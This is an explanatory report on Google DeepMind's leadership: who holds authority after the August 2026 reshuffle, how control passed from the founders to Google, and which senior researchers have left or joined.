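# Google DeepMind: leadership structure and senior personnel changes

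## Who runs Google DeepMind, and what does each leader decide?

Google DeepMind is the artificial-intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It works mainly from London and from Mountain View, California, where Google is based. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for around $650 million, according to Cai, in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, a Reuters report of 5 August 2026. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own team that had worked since 2011 on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. DeepMind had built AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Google Brain had invented the Transformer, the network design behind almost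 all large language models, according to Google DeepMind's website.

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google and has no outside shareholders. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its listed parent company, Alphabet, so the head of Google DeepMind works for him. The laboratory depends on Google for chips, data centres and the products that bring its research to the public.

The best known of those products is Gemini, Google's name for both its main family of AI models, which answer questions, write code and work with images, and the chatbot app that runs on them. The laboratory's older aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Legg recalls in *From academia to industry* that the founders wanted to create agents with general intelligence from the start, and Hassabis now describes AGI as close.

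The current division of authority dates from 5 August 2026, when Google published two messages to staff, by Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The messages set out the two top posts. Google has not published an organisation chart of the laboratory, so information about the reporting lines below those posts has to come from older announcements and the press.

| Name | Title | Remit | Reports to |
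|---|---|---|---|
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Senior vice president, Google DeepMind; chief AI architect, Google | Gemini models, frontier research, the Gemini app and developer teams; final say on major decisions | Sundar Pichai |
| Demis Hassabis | Chair, Google DeepMind; chief scientist, Alphabet; head of Isomorphic Labs | Advice on models and research; long-term AGI strategy; drug discovery | No published line; works closely with Pichai |
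| Shane Legg | Co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist | Questions about AGI and its effects; edits the DeepMind Institute | No published line |
| Lila Ibrahim | Chief AI readiness officer | Preparing institutions and the public for advanced AI | No published line |
| Josh Woodward | Head of the Gemini app | The app | Within Kavukcuoglu's remit |
| Sergey Brin | No executive title; co-founder of Google | Informal influence on model training and resources | Nobody |

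### Koray Kavukcuoglu

Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory day to day. He is a Turkish-born engineer who studied at New York University under the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and has spent 13 years at DeepMind and its successor, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* (2026). He started DeepMind's deep-learning team and led the work on WaveNet, which generates realistic speech, and DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from only the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. At the 2023 merger, Hassabis chose him to lead a new Scientific Board, which was to oversee research direction across the combined unit.

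By 2025 Kavukcuoglu was chief technology officer. In June of that year Pichai also made him a senior vice president and Google's first chief AI architect, with the task of getting Gemini into Google's products faster (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). A fuller version of the Reuters story added that he would report to Pichai as architect and still report to Hassabis as chief technology officer, and that he moved from London to California to do both jobs. The August 2026 change ended his reporting line to Hassabis and greatly enlarged his responsibilities, but he stayed a senior vice president, the rank he had held for fourteen months.

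Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, "Frontier AI research", and the Gemini app and developer teams. One person therefore oversees the research behind the models, their training, and the teams that deliver them to users and developers. He already ran much of this in practice. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, Reuters, 12 August) cites five people who said he had taken over model development more than a year earlier. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a similar account from two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking. Kavukcuoglu told staff that his main concern was a clear path for the Gemini roadmap. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he wrote that the laboratory "must operate with absolute intention and velocity".

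A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on major decisions for the laboratory. In Cai's account, the spokesperson did not say which decisions count as major. Some are partly outside his control, such as how many of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, the laboratory gets. The chips are in short supply, and the laboratory has to share them with Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to other companies. Senior people in the cloud division expect his appointment to ease the dispute over their allocation, according to one of Cai's sources; he had been their main contact in the laboratory even before he moved to California. The day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a staff meeting that several of the laboratory's nontechnical teams were moving into Google's corporate reporting structure, two people said.

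Google DeepMind now has no chief executive. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) notes that some employees see the lower title as a loss of standing for the unit. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that three of the unit's engineers described the change as one more step in Google's absorption of the laboratory. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to Mountain View and told Nolan that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. The title by itself proves little either way, since Hassabis was also running a unit of Google when he was chief executive, and the title gave him no legal independence. Google has also removed one layer of management between Pichai and the Gemini teams, which is a more concrete change.

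### Demis Hassabis and the post of chair

Hassabis ran DeepMind from London before and after its sale to Google. *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015) lists him as a vice president of engineering at Google. He became chief executive of the merged laboratory in 2023, and in 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. He stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026, writing that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture".

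Hassabis now has three jobs, with very different amounts of power. He is still chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, and has the usual authority of that role. The post of chief scientist of Alphabet is new. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would work on research and strategy about the effects of AGI on society and would have few direct reports, which suggests that he won't run a large organisation in that role.

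The third job, chair of Google DeepMind, carries only the authority that the parent company chooses to give it, because Google DeepMind is an internal unit. In an ordinary company, the chair presides over a board of directors that can dismiss the chief executive or refuse a budget. Pichai and Hassabis mentioned no board, vote or veto. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would stay close to Kavukcuoglu and the teams, "advising across models and research". Hassabis likewise wrote that he would advise the laboratory's leaders and work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters".

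On that description, Hassabis can urge Kavukcuoglu to delay a model for more testing or to preserve a research project's computing time, but Kavukcuoglu can decline. Hassabis can then take the matter to Pichai, who can overrule Kavukcuoglu. Google has not disclosed any power for Hassabis to do so himself. This is an inference from the two messages and the spokesperson's remark about the final say, and Google may have privately agreed to give Hassabis more power. His advice also probably carries more weight than other people's because he is a founder with a Nobel Prize and regular access to the chief executive.

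One engineer told Nolan that some colleagues wondered whether Hassabis's new role would lead to him leaving altogether. Google said he had moved into an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, and that he and much of the leadership would stay in London.

### Shane Legg

Legg left academia to co-found DeepMind, and he and Hassabis are the only founders still at the laboratory. In 2015, when Hassabis was a vice president and Suleyman was head of applied AI, Legg gave his title as "AI Researcher". At the 2023 merger, Hassabis named him as one of five people who would choose the members of the Scientific Board.

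Shane Legg is still Chief AGI Scientist, the title he held when Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute on 16 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute publishes essays about AGI and its consequences. Its directors are Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society, and Legg is also managing editor. The institute aims to make academic research accessible to the public and to air differing views, according to Curi (2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The first essays dealt with economic policy, a "new utopianism" and the value of being able to read a model's written reasoning. The institute has also published an essay by Hassabis on how to test the most capable models. According to a notice on its site, none of its content should be taken as Google's official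 view.

So Legg's publicly visible work is argument and forecasting. Pichai put model development and frontier research under Kavukcuoglu, and neither of the 5 August messages gave Legg a role in them.

Legg's forecasts attract attention because he was among the first people to use the term AGI, and because he has been slower than some rivals to say that it has arrived. Under the definition in the institute's launch essay, which Constantin summarises, a system is AGI only if it can match people in every kind of thinking. OpenAI has instead defined AGI by whether a system can do most economically valuable cognitive work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that the age of AGI had begun, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed. Legg replied in the Financial Times that he thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition, according to the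 Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). In the same interview, in September 2026, he kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the sorts of cognitive task people can typically do, which is a lower bar than matching the best human minds.

The forecast is his personal judgement and does not commit the laboratory. He has also told the Financial Times that capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls, and that a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, to slow the release of the most advanced models was "worth considering". Under the August arrangement, Kavukcuoglu is responsible for the timing of Gemini releases.

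### Lila Ibrahim

Ibrahim joined DeepMind in April 2018 as its first chief operating officer, with no background in AI research. She is an electrical engineer who started at Intel as a microprocessor designer and rose there over two decades. She was later chief of staff to the investor John Doerr at Kleiner Perkins and chief operating officer of Coursera, an online-education company. Announcing her appointment, Hassabis wrote that she would help him "design, build and manage our next phase of growth". She went through more than 50 hours of interviews for the job, according to *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana* (Royle, 2026).

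As chief operating officer, she oversaw operations, partnerships and what DeepMind called responsible innovation. She then became chief AI readiness officer, a new post. Royle, writing in August 2026, dates the move only to "earlier this year", so the often-mentioned month of January is possible but unconfirmed. AI Magazine's awards list, *Top100 Women 2026* (2026), describes the job as preparing institutions and societies for the effects of AI, and also credits her with a part in governance, ethics and bringing research into products. It does not specify which teams she directs or whether she can stop or delay anything.

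It is also unclear who took over operations. Royle names no successor, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a chief operating officer in August. Several nontechnical teams are moving into corporate Google, so the lab may no longer need the post in its old form, though Google has not given that as a reason.

### The Gemini app, the research heads and Sergey Brin

The Gemini app has belonged to the laboratory since October 2024, when Google moved the app's team there from its search organisation. Google's *The AI opportunity* describes the move. Sissie Hsiao led the team at the time, and Josh Woodward took over from her in April 2025. Both August 2026 messages mention a "Josh", without a surname or title, alongside Kavukcuoglu as someone Hassabis will advise. This is almost certainly Woodward. Because Pichai put the app under Kavukcuoglu, Woodward's decisions about it are subject to Kavukcuoglu's.

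It is less clear who runs research. In the merger announcement, Hassabis wrote that Zoubin Ghahramani would join the research leadership and report to Kavukcuoglu, and that Eli Collins would be vice president of product (Google DeepMind, 2023). That announcement is three years old, and neither August message mentions either man or the Scientific Board, so it is weak evidence of who holds these posts today. Gemini's technical leadership has changed, because Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, and Oriol Vinyals both left in August. Google did not immediately tell staff what would happen to the departing leaders' teams, some of which had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini.

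Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page, does not appear in the August messages. He holds no executive title, but he sits on Alphabet's board and owns a large block of shares with extra votes. In April 2026 he addressed hundreds of employees and urged the laboratory to move faster, a person familiar with his remarks told Cai. Another source with knowledge of his efforts told Cai that he had used his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can improve itself without human help. By one account, he also backed Kavukcuoglu's rise. An engineer who spoke to Nolan described Brin as "incredibly hands-on" and could not remember seeing Hassabis walk round the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that Hassabis was present and visited Mountain View regularly.

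These accounts all come from people who spoke anonymously, and Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's recent involvement. But the sources agree that he influences what the laboratory works on. Kavukcuoglu may have the final say, but he has to make decisions while Brin, a founder and major shareholder of the parent company, takes a close interest in the same models.

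## How did control pass from the founders to Google?

Google has been DeepMind's only shareholder since 2014, but the founders kept making most of its decisions for years. Google took over that authority in stages, but Hassabis also gained a great deal of power inside Google in 2023 and 2024, even as DeepMind ceased to exist as a separate company.

### The 2014 purchase and the founders' terms

According to Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, which drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale. DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games, so he was in a position to bargain. He wanted Google's money and computing power without losing control, and the two sides agreed that DeepMind would operate as a separate entity. Hodson puts the price at $600 million and Albergotti (2025), in *Google names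 new chief AI architect to advance developments*, puts it at about $500 million, both lower than Reuters' figure.

The most unusual term was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which a person familiar with the transaction told Hodson both parties signed in the year before the purchase. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if and when that technology was developed. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* mentioned plans for an ethics board in January 2014. The board's legal powers are less certain, because the account of them comes from one anonymous person and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

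Even on that account, the agreement covered a technology that nobody had yet built. It did not give the founders control of their budget, and DeepMind depended heavily on its owner's money. In 2017 it lost £282 million, and the £54 million it billed other Alphabet companies was far less than its £200 million staff bill. The founders' everyday independence depended on informal advantages. Many researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and AlphaGo had brought Google valuable publicity. Hassabis also had a sympathiser in Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive and, in Hodson's words, "the closest thing that Hassabis has to a boss". Pichai is now Alphabet's chief executive.

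The agreement about AGI gave little protection to DeepMind's other work. In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind Health, which Suleyman had set up to build Streams, an app that would warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Google announced its own health-care division on 8 November, and DeepMind Health's move into it was announced five days later. Partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that no contracts had yet moved and that none would without the hospitals' consent, but control of the division had passed to Google.

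### The talks on independence

DeepMind's managers also tried to negotiate a more independent legal structure. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal story. The managers had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal form like those used by non-profit groups. Either might have put some decisions outside Alphabet's control, for instance by giving DeepMind a board with its own duties.

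DeepMind got neither, and an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review its work instead. It is unclear what happened to the earlier agreement, but if this board replaced the one Hodson described, the founders had also lost their strongest formal safeguard. Alphabet could still reorganise DeepMind whenever it liked, and did so two years later.

### The merger with Google Brain

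Before April 2023, Alphabet ran DeepMind as a separate company, while Google Brain was part of Google. Pichai then combined them, a decision that Nilay Patel of The Verge attributes to the success of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, launched in late 2022, and to a renewed threat from Microsoft.

Pichai and Hassabis announced the merger to staff on 20 April 2023. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, responsible for developing what he and Pichai called in *Google DeepMind* Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems". Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research, the company's broader computer-science division. Dean reported to Pichai and was to head the most important technical projects, starting with the series of multimodal models that became Gemini. These models handle images and other material as well as text. James Manyika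 took charge of Google Research.

The merger gave Hassabis authority over Google Brain's researchers, whom he had never managed, and over the company's most important model, but it ended DeepMind's separate existence. His authority was incomplete from the start, because the man heading the first big project reported to Pichai. Hassabis (2023) presented the merger in *Announcing Google DeepMind* as a way to work faster and to "simplify the way we make decisions".

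### More teams, then a second route to Pichai

Google continued moving teams under Hassabis in 2024. In April, Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, so that the work needing the most computing power would happen in one place. He explained in *Building for our AI future* that Google's product divisions would then go to the laboratory for models. He also moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams there to bring them closer to the people building the models, although other responsibility teams had gone to a central Trust and Safety group outside the laboratory.

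The Gemini app followed in October. Until then, Hassabis had run model development while another executive ran the chatbot through which most people used the model. Google expected the move to improve feedback between the two teams and get new models into the app faster. In *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw*, Peers called the move overdue because the split had held Google back against OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, adds that Hassabis had demanded more control after a fiasco with AI image generation that year, which suggests that he won this power through his own efforts.

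By the end of 2024, Hassabis was formally in charge of the research, the models and the app. This was probably the most authority any DeepMind founder has had within Google.

The previous arrangement lasted about eight months, until Kavukcuoglu's appointment as chief AI architect in June 2025 gave him a direct line to Pichai alongside his existing one to Hassabis. He had already been working with Google's product leaders to find uses for the models, and Albergotti describes the appointment as making that effort official. Google had commercial reasons to hurry. Reuters noted that it expected to spend $75 billion that year, largely on AI, and that investors wanted returns.

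Kavukcuoglu's new post took no formal power from Hassabis, but Hassabis was no longer the only link between the laboratory's technical work and Google's chief executive. Kavukcuoglu also moved to California for the job. Four people told Cai that in the months after the appointment he became the central figure in shaping Gemini, while some of the laboratory's other leaders lost influence.

### The August 2026 reshuffle

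Pichai and Hassabis told staff about the new arrangement on 5 August 2026, at the end of the working day in London. News of Dean's departure broke minutes later. Most employees learned of the change only as it became public, and staff in the London office were shocked, according to Nolan. When Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive, his formal authority over research, models and the app passed to Kavukcuoglu.

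The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu held a meeting for the whole laboratory. Three people with direct knowledge of it told Cai that the two men promised no change to day-to-day work and said that Kavukcuoglu would stay in charge of Gemini. Hassabis then gave a talk on how AI could advance science and alter society. The two men also announced at the meeting that nontechnical teams would move to corporate Google. This further reduced the laboratory's control, because its head would no longer manage all the staff who supported the research.

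Alphabet's shares fell that day, by around 5% according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and by 4% according to both Cai and Albergotti. The figures probably differ because Fortune published Nolan's article at 2.43 pm in New York, before the stock market closed, while Semafor published Albergotti's in the evening. Neither figure shows how investors reacted to Hassabis's move alone, since they heard about Dean at almost the same time.

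### One decision followed through: who trains the main model?

The training of Google's main AI model shows how authority moved. In 2022 that model was PaLM, a language model that Google's own researchers built. Dean was in effect in charge; The Verge's *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* described him as Google's former AI lead. Hassabis was running a different company that had its own models.

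The merger put Hassabis formally in charge in 2023. Dean and Oriol Vinyals were Gemini's original technical leads. Two of Cai's sources said that Hassabis handed over managing Gemini to his deputies soon after starting it. By the summer of 2025, according to five of her sources, Kavukcuoglu was overseeing model development, though Hassabis was still chief executive. Since August 2026, Kavukcuoglu has also formally held the authority. Constantin points out that he is the only one of Gemini's leads still at Google.

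| When | Formally in charge | In charge in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Jeff Dean, at Google | Dean and Google's own researchers |
| 2023, after the merger | Demis Hassabis | Hassabis at first, then his deputies, with Dean and Vinyals as technical leads |
| Mid-2025 | Demis Hassabis | Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| After August 2026 | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Koray Kavukcuoglu |

No DeepMind founder controlled Google's main model until DeepMind gave up its separate status. Hassabis then formally held that control for a little over three years, but seems to have exercised it closely for a much shorter time.

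### Why did Hassabis step aside?

Google says the change came because Hassabis wanted to concentrate on AGI and science. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Axios reported that Google did not attribute the change to delayed models, and that a spokesperson denied it was connected to Dean's exit.

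Staff who spoke to reporters put more weight on Gemini's troubles. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised it for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and had not released the model by the start of August. Nolan counts three missed deadlines. Two people told Cai that Google held the model back after internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding.

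Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan in August that Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Google conceded that it needed to improve in coding and agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks on its own.

Insiders disagree about the cause. One of Nolan's engineers dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and competing with OpenAI on chat. Two of Cai's sources said that scarce computing power and quarrels among Gemini's many project leaders left coding short of resources. Unnamed company sources told Axios that low morale was partly responsible. Tech Brew, citing CNBC, reported that researchers resented Google's sale of computing power to other AI companies, including Anthropic, while their own projects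 didn't have enough.

The evidence for the main claims is uneven, and most of it is anonymous:

| Claim | Who supports it | Named? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis chose to step back | Hassabis and Pichai; two people who spoke to Albergotti | Hassabis and Pichai only |
| Kavukcuoglu had overseen the models for more than a year | Five people who spoke to Cai | No |
| Weak test results delayed the flagship Gemini model by two months | Two people who spoke to Cai | No |
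| Neglect of coding caused the delays | Three engineers who spoke to Nolan | No |
| Power is moving to California | Three engineers who spoke to Nolan | No; Google denies it |

Adding these numbers together could count the same person twice, since some people may have talked to more than one reporter. The long handover has the strongest support. Hassabis came close to confirming it in the message he and Pichai published, where he told staff that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". The Information went further and played down the whole announcement, saying that Kavukcuoglu had in practice already been running the laboratory.

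The delays are a poor explanation for the choice of successor. If Kavukcuoglu was overseeing the models by mid-2025, he was in charge at about the time the laboratory neglected coding, and Google promoted him anyway. He was also in charge when Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025. The delays may better explain the timing. One of Nolan's engineers thought they might have sped up the shift in power, since Google usually responds to a failing project with a big reorganisation, but the engineer was guessing at Pichai's motives.

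The two explanations differ most over who wanted the change. Albergotti's two sources knew Hassabis's thinking, and people close to him have reason to describe his exit kindly. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, a short digest of a longer news report, mentions executives who had become frustrated with him. Cai recalls earlier Reuters reporting that Hassabis had worked against some projects that could have earned Alphabet money, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. An AI industry source told The Verge that the move was a sign he had lost influence, but was agreeing with a common opinion and offered no inside knowledge.

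Both explanations could easily be true. Hassabis had been losing interest in running a product business while Google was growing more impatient for one, and a new title suited everyone. No published evidence shows that Pichai forced him to go.

### London or California?

Google also denies that power is moving from London to Mountain View. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained committed to its London presence, and Hassabis wrote that he would do his advisory work from the laboratory's new London offices. But OODA Loop's digest cites a dozen people familiar with Google, including current and former staff, who said control was shifting back to Silicon Valley. According to the digest, Kavukcuoglu's desk is beside Brin's. One of Cai's sources said that some London leaders had lost influence over Gemini's technical direction after Kavukcuoglu moved and Hassabis stepped back from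 the model.

Google's denial is credible if it concerns offices and staff, since much of the leadership is staying in London. It is much less credible about who makes decisions, because the person with the final say now works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, while in 2024 the head of the laboratory worked in London. The London staff may keep considerable freedom in research, as the spokesperson promised, but they would now need permission from headquarters to keep it.

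### Gemini 4 and the months since

The launch of the DeepMind Institute in September left the control of models where Pichai had put it.

Gemini 4 was the first big test of the new arrangement. Google described how it developed one version in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in October 2026, and by December Gemini 4 was among the strongest models available to the public. But Google had not regained the lead it held a year earlier. In mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, so Google was third at best, though this was still a clear recovery from August. Kavukcuoglu can take some of the credit, but the reshuffle probably deserves less, because Google had begun training Gemini 4 before it announced the reshuffle.

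## Which senior people have left or joined, and why?

Kavukcuoglu had to finish Gemini 4 without Gemini's three technical co-leads. Noam Shazeer announced on 18 June 2026 that he was going to OpenAI, and Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals left on 5 August to start a company. Between those dates, John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Most of the well-known people who had left the lab earlier also joined a direct competitor or founded a company.

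| Name | Role before leaving | Date | New employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of DeepMind, then vice president at Google | January 2022 | Greylock, then Inflection AI; Microsoft from March 2024 |
| Amar Subramanya | Head of engineering for the Gemini app | July 2025 | Microsoft, then Apple |
| Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai | Computer-vision researchers in Zurich | December 2024 | OpenAI, then Meta |
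| Noam Shazeer | Vice president of engineering, Gemini co-lead | June 2026 | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | Vice president and engineering fellow, leader of AlphaFold | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel | AlphaFold researchers | By August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist, Gemini co-lead | August 2026 | Discovery Loop |
| Oriol Vinyals | Gemini co-lead | August 2026 | Discovery Loop |
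| Sanjay Ghemawat | Google Senior Fellow | August 2026 | Discovery Loop |
| Quoc Le | Researcher, co-founder of Google Brain | August 2026 | Discovery Loop |
| David Silver | Leader of reinforcement-learning research | January 2026 | Ineffable Intelligence |
| Arthur Mensch | Research scientist in Paris | 2023 | Mistral AI |
| Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | Researchers | 2024 | Reflection AI |

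Departures from Google Brain before the merger are easy to confuse with departures from DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever left Google Brain in 2015 to help found OpenAI, and Dario Amodei followed in 2016, five years before co-founding Anthropic. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017, and all eight of its authors, including Shazeer, had left Google by the end of 2023. Hassabis did not manage Google Brain before the merger, so its earlier departures don't show how he ran DeepMind.

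### Mustafa Suleyman and Microsoft

DeepMind put Suleyman on leave in August 2019, and at the end of the year he moved to Google as a vice president working on AI products and policy. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that staff had complained of bullying. Suleyman apologised and said he had driven people too hard. In January 2022 he left Google for the venture-capital firm Greylock. A few months later he founded Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, with Reid Hoffman of Greylock and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher.

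In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff without buying the company. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Microsoft made Suleyman chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and he still held that post on 7 December 2026, according to *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

This was a hiring-and-licensing deal, an arrangement Google has also used. The buyer pays a start-up to license its technology, usually non-exclusively, and the start-up passes much of the money to its investors, much as if they had sold their shares. The founders and selected researchers join the buyer, while the start-up carries on with the remaining staff and can keep using its technology. Because the buyer acquires no shares, it can move faster than in a takeover and may hope to avoid a merger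 review. But regulators can still treat the deal as a merger, as Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did with the Inflection arrangement in September 2024 before clearing it.

Microsoft later recruited from Suleyman's old laboratory. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had hired about 24 people from Google DeepMind, which has thousands of staff, in roughly six months. One of them, Amar Subramanya, had run engineering for the Gemini app, which competes with Microsoft's Copilot. Apple hired him from Microsoft that December as vice president for AI.

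### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI hired three of Google DeepMind's computer-vision researchers in December 2024 to open an office in Zurich, and lost all three to Meta about six months later. Shazeer was a much bigger loss for Google. He joined the company in 2000 and left in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had built with Daniel De Freitas, according to *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. They then founded Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Google brought Shazeer back in 2024 as co-lead of Gemini, but he left for OpenAI less than two years later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's first day.

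The day after Shazeer's announcement, Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years at the laboratory. *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) gives his title as vice president and engineering fellow. *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the move and that Jumper said he would rest before starting. He thanked Hassabis for taking a chance on him by letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after he finished his doctorate. Hassabis replied that AlphaFold had shown the field what AI could do for science and medicine.

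Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two London-based AlphaFold veterans, had also joined Anthropic by August, when Nolan wrote about the exits. Anthropic therefore gained three people who had worked together on DeepMind's most celebrated scientific project.

### Jeff Dean and Discovery Loop

As Google's chief scientist since the merger, Dean had great technical standing at the laboratory but did not run it. According to the AI education company SmarterX, he joined Google in 1999 as its 30th employee, co-founded Google Brain, and contributed to Google Search, Google Translate and the company's AI chips. Hassabis's new post of chief scientist covers all of Alphabet, unlike Dean's, which covered Google. Neither of the August messages to staff named anyone to take over Dean's work.

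Pichai's message mentioned only two people leaving, Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, an engineer who had built much of Google's computing infrastructure with him. Constantin (2026), in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*, pointed out the same day that the new company's website listed two more founders, Quoc Le and Vinyals. Vinyals's departure meant that Gemini was losing a second technical lead. He had come to Google in 2013 after a short exchange of emails with Dean, and he wrote in his farewell that the person who brought him in was now challenging him "to take the next leap".

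Their company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that commits a profit-making company to a stated public purpose. The founders want to automate the research cycle, with AI systems running experiments and using the results to improve what they try next. They planned to start with machine learning research, with their own company as the first customer, and then move into other sciences and engineering, according to Dean's launch message, reproduced in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop* by Jordan Jacobs and Dean. Jacobs represents Radical Ventures, one of the company's lead investors.

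The four had worked together for 14 to 30 years, but Steven Levy, who interviewed them for Wired, reported that the idea for the company was only weeks old when they left. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion and employed 43 people by 2 December. He also wrote that it had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and that its staff were at least ten times as productive as people he had seen elsewhere. He did not say how he measured productivity or how many of the 43 came from Google.

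Alphabet was among the company's investors. In his August message to staff, Pichai presented the launch as a friendly parting. He said Google was a founding investor and cloud-computing partner and would also collaborate with the company on a research framework for machine-learning systems.

Alphabet has a stake in Discovery Loop, so Google stands to gain if the start-up succeeds. It does not stand to gain in the same way from Shazeer's work at OpenAI. The size of the stake is not public, and neither side has published anything that gives Google a right to the start-up's discoveries. Discovery Loop may also compete with Google, since using AI to speed up AI research is one of the goals Brin has reportedly been pushing at the laboratory.

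### Other companies founded by former staff

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left in January 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company focuses on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Silver has argued that AI needs to learn much more from its own experience and depend less on text written by people. A new company let him pursue research that differed from the main business of building large language models.

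Arthur Mensch worked at DeepMind's Paris office before founding Mistral AI in 2023 with two researchers from Meta. Mistral became one of Europe's main developers of language models. In 2024 Misha Laskin, who had worked on Gemini, and Ioannis Antonoglou, one of the engineers behind AlphaGo, founded Reflection AI in the United States. The company started with coding agents and later turned to models whose weights anyone can download.

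Mensch left before Gemini existed, and Laskin and Antonoglou left well before its troubles in 2026. The missed release dates may have led more people to leave that summer, but researchers had already been leaving to start companies.

### Arrivals through licensing deals

Google has also used hiring-and-licensing deals to bring in senior people. In August 2024, Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 colleagues joined Google DeepMind from Character.AI, while the rest of the start-up's staff stayed. 钛媒体 puts the price at about $2.7 billion. Much of that money bought out Character.AI's shareholders, so it was not simply the cost of employing Shazeer. Google still spent a very large sum to bring back Shazeer, who had left over an unreleased chatbot, and he then went to OpenAI.

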